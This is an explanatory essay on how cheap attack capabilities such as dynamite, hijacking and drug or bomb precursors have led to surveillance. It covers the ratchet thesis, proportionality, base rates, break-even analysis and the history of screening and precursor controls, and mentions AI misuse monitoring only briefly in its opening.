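# Cheap attack capabilities, disproportionate surveillance, and the monitoring of AI misuse

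## How a cheap threat can lead to lasting surveillance

A cheap attack capability is a way of causing serious harm that individuals or small groups can obtain with little money, skill or organisation. Dynamite became one in the nineteenth century. Aircraft hijacking, home-made explosives, small drones and synthetic DNA have since raised similar fears. Governments and companies have often responded by searching passengers, recording who buys certain chemicals, collecting telephone records and checking orders for genetic material. Most of the people they monitor pose no threat. In the 2020s, companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems began similar monitoring, watching their users for attempts to build weapons or break into computers.

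When only a few states and organised groups can do serious damage, a government can watch them and leave everyone else alone. Once almost anyone can do it, the government no longer knows whom to watch, and watching everyone starts to seem prudent. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) told a US Senate committee that the power to cause catastrophe was passing from states to stateless groups, blurring the line between policing, which reacts to crimes, and national security, which tries to prevent attacks. Preventing an attack requires information about people who have not yet done anything. Taipale was somewhat reassured that attacks large enough to endanger a country still needed organisation, which leaves traces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drops that assumption in his "vulnerable world hypothesis" and imagines a technology so destructive and easy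 to use that only near-total surveillance could contain it.

A government can sometimes avoid watching everyone by monitoring a chokepoint, a step that an attacker must take but few other people do, such as buying a listed chemical or ordering certain DNA. It can then check thousands of people instead of millions.

Critics of monitoring tend to treat three separate complaints as one. A measure is lasting if it outlives the emergency, intrusive if it reaches far into private life, and disproportionate if the money it takes and the liberty it removes outweigh the harm it prevents. Reinforced cockpit doors have stayed on airliners for more than twenty years, but they reveal nothing about passengers, and the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart judged them cost-effective in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). A warrant to read one suspect's messages for a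 month is highly intrusive, but it is temporary and may well be proportionate. Posting a guard at every rural bus stop for two weeks would waste a lot of money, but it would be neither intrusive nor lasting. Evidence that a power outlived its emergency therefore doesn't show that it was disproportionate.

### The ratchet

The surveillance ratchet is the pattern in which monitoring grows in an emergency and afterwards shrinks only partly or not at all. The idea derives from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) by the economic historian Robert Higgs. The book covers the growth of American government in general during the twentieth century, focusing on wars and depressions. *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Givens, 2013) applied the argument to anti-terrorism laws and the difficulty of scaling them back.

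*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) describes how crises lead to new government powers. In ordinary times, most proposals for such powers fail because each has organised opponents. After a shock, frightened people want the government to do something, without much idea of what, and the usual opposition gives way. Officials turn first to plans they already have. According to Higgs, the USA PATRIOT Act, the policing and surveillance law that Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. If he is right, those provisions were not designed for the threat they were supposed to meet.

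The new power then gains supporters. A legislative committee oversees it, a bureau runs it, and private firms sell to the bureau, and all of them stand to lose if it ends. Higgs adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than they fought to get it. A programme benefits a few people who care a great deal about it and burdens many who each care only a little.

When a danger fades, the managers of agencies created to meet it look for other work. The US War Finance Corporation steered capital to priority industries during the First World War, and after the armistice its managing director turned it to financing farm exports. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, founded to build ships for the war, became a government-owned shipping line. In surveillance this is called function creep, the use of a monitoring power or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. Data are easier to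 repurpose than ships, because a register of buyers or travellers can serve a second purpose at almost no extra cost.

The last stage is an incomplete return. Higgs's standard here is stricter than the popular version of the thesis, because he compares the outcome with the level the old trend would have reached as well as the level before the crisis. Suppose an agency watches 100 people and the number grows by 2% a year. After an attack it watches 200, and ten years after the start it is down to 130. On the old trend it would be watching about 122, so the ratchet accounts for only 8 of the extra 30. A simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect wherever monitoring was already growing. The general thesis is hard to test because Higgs drew his curve schematically, for a composite of government's "size, scope, and power" that nobody has a ready way to measure.

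He also ranked what a crisis leaves behind, from least to most durable: new personnel, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. A sunset clause applies to the statutes. It ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so supporters must assemble a majority to keep the power, rather than opponents having to assemble one to repeal it. It does not directly affect the agency, its trained staff or the court precedents.

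Repeated attacks can have a similar effect even without vested interests. Ackerman (2004), a constitutional lawyer, feared a cycle in which each attack produces repressive laws, another group strikes anyway, and the public demands even harsher laws. Cheap capabilities make this cycle more likely because no law is likely to stop everyone who could use them.

### Objections to the ratchet

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that any general ratchet exists. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they answered civil libertarians who wanted judges to hold the government to its ordinary limits during an emergency, partly because they believed powers granted then would never be fully given up. Posner and Vermeule could find no mechanism in the theory that would let government powers expand but stop them from contracting. They also thought the theory made implausible assumptions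 about the people who consent to emergency powers, since someone who expects a temporary power to become permanent will presumably count that against granting it. They attributed the long rise of the American executive to technology and demography, and noted that individual rights may have expanded as well.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objects on empirical grounds. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western countries were well on the way to larger government before 1914.

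The public may also learn something from an attack. In a reply to a critic of their article, Posner and Vermeule argued that an attack can show the benefits of better security to be far greater than people had believed, with thousands of lives at stake rather than hundreds. People who then support tighter security, at a moderate loss of liberty, may be recalculating rather than panicking. Vermeule (2008) gave a more exact test. Executives usually do gain authority in emergencies, so the test is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

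Higgs can answer some of these objections. He supplies a mechanism, but it applies to programmes and budgets, whereas Posner and Vermeule were writing about constitutional powers. Surveillance programmes are much like the wartime corporations. They have contractors and career staff, and their cost is spread thinly across a population that often does not know about them. Secrecy also weakens the argument from rational consent, because voters cannot weigh the permanence of a programme they have never heard of. Sweden shows that a government can grow large without a war, but wars elsewhere may still have added lasting growth. Some lasting effects would also not appear in spending figures. In a blog post for History News Network, *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs cited an account of how government service in the Second World War gave a generation of educated Americans a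 taste for power, which they took back to their law offices and classrooms.

Vermeule's question is harder to answer. If a danger is permanent, a permanent response may be correct, and cheap attack capabilities, such as dynamite, tend to remain available once invented. The ratchet is therefore more useful as a hypothesis about particular powers than as a law of politics. It is most plausible where a programme has organised supporters and little visibility, collects data with other uses, and has no expiry date.

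### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to judge whether a measure goes too far. The test usually requires a measure to have a legitimate aim, be able to advance that aim, be the least intrusive way to do so, and have benefits that justify its harm to rights.

Suppose a government orders messaging companies to scan every private message for bomb-making instructions. Preventing bombings is a legitimate aim. Scanning can probably advance it enough to satisfy courts, which generally require only some contribution, even if some plotters move to an app the order doesn't cover. The scan's intrusiveness is harder to defend, because checks on the sale of explosive ingredients, or warrants against known suspects, might work about as well while leaving most people's messages alone. If the scan survives that comparison, judges must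 still weigh the bombings it might prevent against the exposure of everyone's correspondence, and they can strike it down even if nothing less intrusive would work as well. European courts have used this kind of reasoning to limit bulk collection, the gathering of records on a whole population without individual suspicion.

The test gives a government a reason to look for narrower measures before it legislates. But much depends on how courts interpret "about as well", because a narrower measure nearly always catches slightly less, and a government can say so. The final weighing has no common unit of measurement. Judges also depend on the government for most of what they know about the threat, some of it secret, and they tend to defer in an emergency. They usually review one measure at a time, so ten modest programmes may each pass when the ten together would not. A measure ruled proportionate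 in the month after an attack may no longer be so five years later, but a court will not say so until somebody brings a new case.

### Base rates

Whether a measure can advance its aim is partly a matter of arithmetic. The base rate is the share of real attackers among all the people or transactions checked, and for terrorism it is tiny. Imagine a country of 100 million people with 100 plotters among them, so that the base rate is one in a million. The police have a check that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is far better than anything they are likely to have. It flags 99 plotters. It also flags about 100,000 harmless people, each of them a false positive. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

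99 ÷ (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. If investigators spend ten hours on each flagged person, they will need a million hours, roughly the working year of 550 people, and almost all of it will go on the innocent. Real ratios may be much worse. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, put a figure a hundred times higher in the title of a review of prediction software. A US National Research Council report of 2008 concluded, in words that Tunkelang, in *NRC Report*, passed on, that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable" as a goal.

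In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) distinguished between following links from a known suspect and searching everybody's records for a suspicious pattern. Before the attacks of 2001, the US government already knew of two of the hijackers, one of whom was in the San Diego telephone book, and several of the plotters shared addresses, telephone numbers or credit cards. Following those leads could have disrupted the plot. Jonas and Harper argued that pattern searches are suited to predicting what shoppers will buy and detecting credit-card fraud, because companies have millions of past cases to learn from, but not to finding terrorists, because there are too few past cases.

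Taipale thought this argument misdescribed the technique. A marketing firm sorts strangers by their purchases, while an intelligence analyst looks for links among people and can rank them for a further look without declaring anyone guilty. The software also doesn't have to learn from attacks, which are rare. It can combine models of more common events, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. In the invented country, raising the share of plotters from one in a million to one in 1,000 is an enormous gain if the next step is a glance at a file, but disastrous if it is an arrest. Taipale therefore wanted such tools to guide investigations and never to serve as proof.

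A second test with the same error rates, applied to the 100,099 flagged people, would leave about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people, so about half the flags would be correct. That holds only if the second test's errors are independent of the first test's. They may not be, because a chemistry teacher with unusual travel habits who looks odd to one algorithm will quite possibly look odd to the next.

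Monitoring a chokepoint can catch as many plotters with less surveillance. Suppose all 100 plotters must buy a certain chemical that only 100,000 people buy. The original check, applied only to the buyers, catches the same 99 plotters and wrongly flags about 100 people. The check is no more accurate than before, but the base rate of plotters among the people checked is a thousand times higher, and 99.9 million people are no longer checked at all. This approach depends on whether plotters really need the chemical.

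Jonas and Harper favour following links from suspects. Taipale, on the other side of the debate, agrees that a frequent-flyer number shared with a known terrorist deserves investigation, but notes that finding that link may mean screening everyone who shares a number. An agency can therefore accept the case for starting from suspects and still ask for everybody's records.

The arithmetic has several limitations. It treats a missed pipe bomb and a missed pathogen as equal errors. It assumes that attackers do not adapt, although Taipale replies that avoidance can itself give people away, as when British forces in Northern Ireland watched the side roads around a roadblock for people trying to avoid it. It ignores deterrence, because plotters who give up are not counted. False positives may also fall repeatedly on the same minority, which the total would not show. With only 100 plotters, most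 of them unknown, no one could establish that the check catches 99% of them.

### Break-even analysis

Even an accurate check may cost more than it saves. Analysts seldom know how many attacks to expect, which makes it hard to compare the cost of a security measure with the attacks it prevents. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank critical of cost-benefit analysis, points out that the White House budget office leaves nearly all homeland security rules out of its yearly tally of costs and benefits because judgements about the likelihood and severity of a future attack are conjectural. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends break-even analysis to regulators who cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. They work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost, and then consider whether that is believable.

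For a security measure the formula is

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of attacks prevented)

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year, a typical attack would do $500 million of damage, and the programme prevents half of all attacks. To break even, it would have to stop two attacks a year, which means there would have to be four without it ($1 billion ÷ ($500 million × 0.5) = 4).

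Mueller and Stewart applied this method to the rise in American domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001, which they estimated at $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra spending cut the risk by half.

| Kind of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
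| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

They counted 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks within the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths, and concluded that the increase had been too large. The same method gave a more favorable result for the FBI. Assuming a 90% reduction in risk, which is generous, its counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion would pay for itself by averting one attack on the scale of 2001 every 60 years.

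The table also shows a weakness in the method. The answer changes by a factor of 50,000 between the top and bottom rows, so the conclusion depends largely on which kind of attack is chosen. Rare catastrophes make this worse. Suppose the invented $1 billion programme also halves a yearly one-in-1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. That reduction alone is worth $2.5 billion a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the reduction is worth $250 million, and the programme must again prevent ordinary attacks to justify its cost. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is right. Officials who respond by planning for the worst case can also make mistakes. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) describes a US scoring system that added the likelihood of an attack to its consequences when it should have multiplied them, so a target nobody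 would ever attack could still rank high for protection.

The share of attacks prevented should include those deterred, but no one observes the attacks that never began. Mueller and Stewart suspect that deterrence has a small effect, because a determined attacker can usually find a less protected target and because there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were working. This evidence is suggestive but thin. It also concerns terrorists with guns and home-made bombs, and may not apply to a weapon with few substitutes.

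The largest omission from the $75 billion is privacy. The figure also excludes roughly $50 billion a year in other costs, such as time spent in airport queues. Sunstein's approach at least shows where a value for privacy is needed. If the $1 billion programme prevents three attacks a year, it saves $1.5 billion and leaves a surplus of $500 million, or $5 for each of 100 million people. The programme fails if the monitoring costs the average person more than $5 a year in lost privacy. Sunstein doubts that regulators know what people would pay to protect their privacy online, and grants that willingness to pay may be the wrong measure of dignity. Higgs notes that emergency surveillance in American wars reached pacifists and religious objectors, and that some people who might have organised opposition kept quiet. Their silence also harmed citizens whom no one was watching, so some of the damage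 is not a private loss.

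## Dynamite, aircraft hijacking and the first screening systems, 1867 onwards

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist, patented dynamite in 1867. Nitroglycerine was a powerful explosive but liable to go off when jolted, and Nobel made it safe to carry by soaking it into a porous earth. His main customers were miners and railway builders. Between January 1881 and February 1885 the Fenians, Irish republicans with much of their organisation in the United States, used dynamite and similar explosives against British barracks, railway stations and public buildings. A bomb on the London Underground injured about 70 people in October 1883, and another exploded in the chamber of the House of Commons in January 1885. The whole campaign killed four people and injured 86.

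### The Explosive Substances Act

On 5 April 1883 police in London arrested a man who had about 90 kilograms of liquid, apparently nitroglycerine, in rubber bags. Sir William Harcourt, the Home Secretary, reported the seizure to the Commons the same day, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. He gave notice of a bill on Friday 6 April, and it passed every stage in both Houses on Monday 9 April, after a few hours in the Lords.

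The bill set a penalty of up to 14 years' penal servitude for possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances, unless the accused could show a lawful purpose. Its definition of explosives also covered their ingredients. Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition in the Lords, pointed out that these included sulphuric acid, alcohol and sawdust. He accepted that there was an emergency and was willing to grant temporary powers, but protested, according to Hansard, that "no emergency can justify a permanent measure of this description". The Lord Chancellor replied that this particular conspiracy might pass away, but the danger was permanent and called for a permanent remedy, because explosives would still be easy to make, move and use.

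That argument supports a permanent crime of possessing bombs better than it supports the rest of the bill. One clause allowed an inquiry with compulsory questioning before anyone had been charged, and Viscount Cranbrook noted that Parliament had limited the same power in Ireland to three years. Adding that limit would have meant sending the bill back to the Commons, and Lord Kimberley, who was steering it through the Lords for the government, objected that nobody could say what the Commons would do with it. The Spectator defended the haste in *The Dynamite Bill* (1883), calling this one of the rare emergencies in which "deliberation is in itself an evil". The Act, which prosecutors in Britain still use, did contain one lasting safeguard, requiring the Attorney General's consent for any prosecution.

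### From the Special Irish Branch to a political police

The Act set punishments for bombers, but the police still had to find them. The Metropolitan Police set up a Special Irish Branch to do this in 1883, and it became the Special Branch in 1887, according to The National Archives' *Metropolitan Police* catalogue entry. By then the bombing had been over for two years, which suggests that the branch did not simply track the threat. *A Long and Complicated Inquiry* (2021), a chapter in a history of the branch, reports that 73 of London's 313 detectives were working on Fenianism at the end of 1886. Early in 1887 the force got approval for 26 more, partly to form the new branch.

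Special Branch's targets then expanded from Irish republicans to anarchists, trade unionists and suffragettes, according to Solomon's *State Surveillance, Political Policing and Counter-Terrorism in Britain*. Its remit grew much faster than its size, and as late as the mid-1960s it had only about 300 officers, all in London. Other police forces created their own branches after the mass protests of 1967 and 1968, and Statewatch's *Special Branch more than doubles in size* put the national total at 1,638 officers in 1978 and 4,247 in 2002. Dynamite can hardly explain that later growth, much of which coincided with the Cold War and the conflict in Northern Ireland, but the branch created in the 1880s gave later governments an institution they could enlarge.

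The worst excesses came from a Special Branch squad that began in 1968 and placed undercover officers in political groups for years at a time. The Undercover Policing Inquiry, which opened in 2015, published its first findings on the squad in 2023. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *UCPI Interim Report conclusions*, the inquiry found that neither public order nor the fear of subversion justified long-term intrusion into the lives of thousands of left-wing activists, and that the squad's help in policing the most serious disorder had been "minimal". The Metropolitan Police merged London's Special Branch into a counter-terrorism command in 2006, ending its use of that name. In 2026 the Home Office was consulting on the inquiry's future. The Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, in *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026), reported that people the squad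 had spied on were boycotting the official questionnaire, which they considered a pretext for closing the inquiry.

Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, credits the early branch with preventing several anarchist bombings in the 1890s, when Britain largely escaped the attacks that hit France, Spain and Italy. Osborne (2013), in *The Terrorist Cell*, attributes the disappearance of organised Irish terrorism after 1896 mainly to the popularity of Home Rule (limited self-government for Ireland), and also to British spies who had reached the top of Clan na Gael, an Irish-American organisation behind some of the bombings. In both cases the police used informers against particular groups, and nobody kept a register of everyone who bought dynamite.

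### The campaign against the anarchists

Anarchists used bombs in attacks across Europe and the Americas. Jensen calculates that, outside Russia, they killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 between 1880 and 1914, with guns and daggers as well as explosives. The toll was small for 34 years, but the victims included presidents, prime ministers and kings, and newspapers presented unrelated attacks as one worldwide conspiracy. The violence was far worse in Russia, where political killings reached 4,000 in 1906 and 1907 alone, in conditions close to civil war. By one estimate, anarchists committed at least half of those killings.

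After an Italian anarchist murdered Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland, European governments met in Rome in November 1898 for the first international conference on terrorism. The French ambassador thought its final protocol worthless, but the police chiefs held two secret side meetings and agreed to exchange more information. The conference also spread the *portrait parlé*, a standard way of describing a face by fixed features such as the shape of the ear. A French delegate promised that, after officers had taken thirty two-hour lessons, the method would work like "a universal eye" on known criminals.

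In March 1904 ten states went further and agreed a secret protocol in St Petersburg, which set procedures for expelling anarchists and called for a central anti-anarchist office in each country. Britain, France, Italy and the United States stayed out. By early 1914 several members had stopped letting their police deal directly with foreign forces over expulsions, and the First World War ended the protocol except among Germany and its allies. This international surveillance arrangement against a cheap weapon therefore lapsed, though national police forces kept what they had built.

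Jensen attributes the decline in anarchist violence only partly to policing. Dynamite was no harder to get in 1910 than in 1890, yet attacks declined in Italy and France and continued in Spain. Italy built a network of police and informers abroad after an anarchist shot King Umberto in 1900, and the network seems to have stopped several plots. Giovanni Giolitti, Italy's dominant politician of the period, also tolerated unions and strikes, refused to pass special anti-anarchist laws and kept assassins' pictures out of the newspapers. Spain passed special laws, and its police tortured prisoners, which produced martyrs and revenge attacks. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and since Italy improved its intelligence and its politics at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

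Informers also caused some of the violence. In 1902 a former informer, recently dismissed by the Italian police in London, bought a revolver with their money, travelled to Brussels and fired at the King of Belgium. In Barcelona, the authorities paid Joan Rull to help find bombs, some of which he planted himself.

### The hijacking wave

Hijacking an airliner in the 1960s took little more than a ticket and a gun. A passenger first diverted a US airliner to Cuba in May 1961, and there were seven more US hijackings by the end of 1967. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counts 124 from 1968 to 1972. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) counts attempts on flights from US airports, including private planes, and reports 20 in 1968 and a peak of 39 in 1969. Attempts continued at roughly two a month from 1970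 to 1972, then fell to two in all of 1973. Landes excludes small private aircraft and counts one that year.

At first the government tried to avoid searching everyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened a task force in February 1969. Koerner (2013) recounts in *The Skies Belong to Us* that its members knew the airlines had enough political influence to block anything that annoyed their customers. John Dailey, the agency's chief psychologist, studied more than seventy past hijackings to work out what the hijackers had in common. Reighard and Dailey (1978) describe the resulting system in *Task force deterrence of air piracy*. It combined a behavioural profile with a metal detector, which airline staff used only on passengers who fitted the profile. The profile's criteria were secret, but some leaked out: being a man between 15 and 55, having a one-way ticket and paying in cash.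 From late 1970 the government also put armed marshals, about 1,200 at the peak, on some flights.

In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted from a Boeing 727, and nobody ever found him. Seventeen people tried to copy him within about a year, and all failed. In January 1972 the FAA ordered airlines to tighten screening using any of several methods. Dugan and colleagues find no sign that this reduced hijackings from US airports. The government then dropped the profile as a filter and required airlines to search every passenger and cabin bag electronically from 5 January 1973.

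### Did screening stop the hijackings?

In February 1973, within weeks of the searches starting, the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and the FAA required a police officer at every passenger checkpoint. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the searches from the effects of these two changes.

Landes approached the problem by working out how strongly hijackings had responded, up to the end of 1972, to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast what would have happened from 1973 to September 1976 without universal screening and with the chance of arrest stuck at its 1972 level. The forecast was 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred. (His closing summary says 67, but his cost figures fit 60.)

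He also tested whether hijacking was a fad that was dying out anyway. If it was, measures of American law enforcement should have "predicted" hijackings abroad about as well as those at home, and they did not. His totals allow a cruder check. Hijackings outside the United States fell from 174 in 1968 to 1972 to 56 afterwards. Had American hijackings fallen in proportion from their 1968 to 1972 total of 124, there would have been about 40 after 1972 (124 × 56 ÷ 174), but there were 11. This comparison probably understates the effect of screening, since foreign airports were also adopting detectors.

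Dugan and colleagues used a larger set of cases, 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985. They used a hazard model to estimate how quickly one attempt followed another and how much each policy slowed the pace, adjusting for the long-term trend and the success of recent hijackings. They had to treat the metal detectors, the Cuban agreement and the checkpoint police as a single package. Their estimates for the package, converted into percentages, are as follows.

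| Hijacking attempts | Cases | Change in rate after early 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | Yes |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |

The estimated chance that a hijacking attempt from a US airport would succeed also fell from 30% to 5%. This matters because each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States inspired an estimated two more attempts, according to an earlier study by Holden that Dugan and colleagues summarise.

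The table includes too few terrorist hijackings to show that screening doesn't work on terrorists. The estimate is a fall of almost half, with a margin of error running from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of 17%. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new rules applied first and most strictly.

The Cuban agreement explains only part of the fall in hijackings. Cuba's attitude did matter, since Dugan and colleagues estimate that attempts to reach the island fell by about a third after it made hijacking a crime in October 1970. But Landes found that the share of hijackers heading for Cuba dropped from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, so an agreement that deterred everyone heading there would have left the other three-quarters. Even when he credited the agreement with all the deterrence from a higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun, his figures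 imply that screening prevented between 21 and 41 hijackings.

Screening was probably the main reason hijackings fell in 1973, and later events support this. Cuba withdrew from the agreement in 1977, but hijackings from US airports did not reach 20 a year again until 1980. Many of the hijackers that year were Cuban refugees who wanted to go home and threatened crews with bottles of petrol, which metal detectors cannot find. There were 21 attempts in 1983. Screening worked best against people with guns, and denying hijackers somewhere to go still helped.

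### What it cost

Landes put the net cost of screening at $194 million up to September 1976, or about 26 cents a passenger. That is $3.2 million to $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, depending on how much of the prevention is credited to the Cuban agreement. He left out the time passengers spent waiting.

He then calculated the break-even point. Screening reduced a passenger's chance of being hijacked by between 1.2 and 3.4 in a million. To justify the 26 cents per passenger, being hijacked would have to be as bad for the average passenger as losing $77,000 to $219,000 in 1974 dollars. That seems too much for an unplanned night in Havana, but it may be too little for a hijacking with a real chance of death. The answer again depends on the type of attack, and in 1973 almost nobody was considering the possibility that hijackers would fly an airliner into a building.

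### Searches without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need some reason to suspect a person before they search that person's bag. In *United States v. Davis* (1973), a federal appeals court heard the case of a man found with a loaded gun in his briefcase at San Francisco airport two years earlier. An airline employee had searched the briefcase, but the court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had designed the screening programme.

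The judges nevertheless upheld screening in principle as an administrative search, a category that covers inspections with a regulatory purpose, such as fire safety, rather than criminal investigations. Screening was meant to keep weapons off aircraft, so it could succeed by deterring armed people from flying, even if it caught no one. The court required that the search be no more extensive than necessary to find weapons or explosives with current technology, that officials confine it in good faith to that purpose, and that passengers be free to avoid it by not flying. The judges recognized the risk that airport screening might turn into a general hunt for evidence of crime.

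In *United States v. Aukai* (2007) the same appeals court narrowed the right to leave. It held that passengers cannot back out once the search has begun, because otherwise an attacker could keep testing the checkpoint until one attempt got through. The limit on what searches may be for has lasted better, although screeners who come across drugs can still call the police. In 2009, after officers at St Louis airport detained a political campaigner who was carrying about $4,700 in cash, the government told screeners that they may not search for evidence of crimes unrelated to transport security.

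### Why the checkpoint suited screening

Very few passengers were hijackers. Landes's figures imply about 730 million passengers in the period he studied, so airlines searched between 12 and 18 million people for each hijacking they prevented. Screening on this scale was workable because a false positive was usually a belt buckle or a bunch of keys, which a guard could clear up in seconds. A system that opened an investigation into everyone it flagged would have been overwhelmed.

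Checkpoint staff also looked for weapons, whereas Dailey's profile and the Special Branch's informers were used to guess at intentions. An unarmed man with a one-way ticket and a radical pamphlet could walk through. In 1973 the search created no file, so there was little for another agency to use. Everyone was searched, including members of Congress, so nobody was singled out and the people inconvenienced were well placed to complain.

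Hijackers had to board an aeroplane, so officials could screen them beforehand. A bomber with dynamite could leave a bag in any railway station, and searching every passenger on the Underground would have brought London to a halt. Hijacking attempts had also been frequent enough, at about 25 a year, for officials to see within months whether a measure was working. Few of the later threats in this history have provided that kind of evidence.

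### The checkpoint after 2001

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 passed through the checkpoints with small knives, which the rules at the time allowed. Screening had been designed to stop hijackers who intended to land the aircraft. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) that November and made most airport screeners federal employees. Further rules followed particular plots. A British man tried to light explosives in his shoe on a flight to Miami in December 2001, and by 2006 all passengers had to take off their shoes. In August 2006 British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and within weeks liquids were limited to 100 millilitres per container. Body scanners spread after a man hid a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in 2009.

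These layers are harder to justify than the original metal detector. Test results leaked in 2015 showed that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In tests two years later, screeners reportedly failed around 80% of the time. The testers knew the system's weaknesses better than most terrorists would, and screening may still deter plotters who expect to be caught. But if screeners miss that much, attacks are probably so rare in good part because few people want to carry them out.

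Stewart and Mueller counted 31 attacks on aircraft and 20 on airports in the United States and Europe from 1998 to 2011, together about 0.5% of all terrorist attacks. This low share could reflect good security as easily as low risk, so it doesn't show whether the spending is worthwhile. Their estimates for individual measures are more useful. In a 2008 study, they estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and air marshals about $180 million. The government had brought back air marshals in large numbers after 2001. Regulators at the time would typically spend $1 million to $10 million to save a life. Stewart and Mueller later estimated that body scanners would have to stop more than one attack every two years to justify their cost.

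The whole system costs far more per passenger than it did in the 1970s. The TSA screened roughly 900 million passengers in 2024 on a budget of about $11 billion, or about $12 each. Landes's figure of 26 cents per passenger would be less than $2 in 2024 dollars, although the TSA figure also covers checked luggage and air marshals.

Officials have since dropped or relaxed some of these measures. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies, a programme under which air marshals secretly followed selected travellers, saying that it cost $200 million a year and had not stopped any attacks. In July it stopped requiring passengers to take off their shoes, nearly two decades after the rule became universal. That year the European Union also approved scanners that can check larger bottles, and in January 2026 Heathrow finished installing similar machines and began allowing containers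 of up to two litres. In these cases better technology let officials relax a rule without admitting that it had been unnecessary.

Travellers have sometimes had to give more information in return for a lighter search. Those who join the TSA's PreCheck scheme, which began in 2011, could keep their shoes on long before everyone else, but they had to provide fingerprints and pass a background check. Identification rules have also tightened for domestic flights. In 1973 a passenger with no weapon could board without showing the government any identification. Since May 2025 the agency has enforced stricter identity-document rules, and at many airports a camera now compares the traveller's face with the photograph on the document.

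## Controls on drug and bomb ingredients, 1988 to 2026

Most people who make synthetic drugs or home-made explosives have to buy chemicals, and in the late 1980s governments began to monitor the sales. Most of these chemicals, called precursors, also have lawful uses, which makes them hard to ban. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) of its rules on bomb ingredients notes that shampoo, pesticides and printer ink contain low concentrations of them. In 1988 a United Nations convention required its members to stop precursors from reaching illegal drug makers, and the United States passed its first precursor law the same year.

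### Watching purchases instead of people

A precursor law lists the substances it covers. Officials usually rank them, because a chemical that forms the core of a drug and has few lawful buyers needs different treatment from a common solvent. The EU's drug rules have four categories, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). The strictest covers chemicals essential to making a drug, and a looser one covers bulk chemicals with many legitimate uses.

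A company that trades in the most sensitive substances needs a licence, which officials can refuse. For other substances, it may only have to register, so that officials know it exists. Before a sale, the seller does a know-your-customer check to verify who the buyer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. Limits on quantity or concentration separate household purchases from industrial ones. The seller keeps a record, such as a logbook, that police can consult. If something looks wrong, such as a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, the seller sends the authorities a suspicious transaction report.

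Records of chemical purchases reveal little about people's lives compared with a search of everyone's messages. A pharmacy logbook may show that a customer had a cold in March, but not who the customer's friends are or what the customer believes. Much of the information stays with the seller unless the police ask for it. These controls depend on criminals needing a listed chemical and on sellers noticing odd purchases. Later measures that use the same approach include the screening of DNA orders and proposed customer checks for computing power.

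### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The best evidence on whether such controls work comes from methamphetamine. Its main precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are also ingredients of cold medicines. Making them takes a complex industrial process that relatively few factories carry out, so governments can monitor the supply at those factories.

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two large suppliers whose products were reaching illegal laboratories. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used California data to measure what happened next.

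| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
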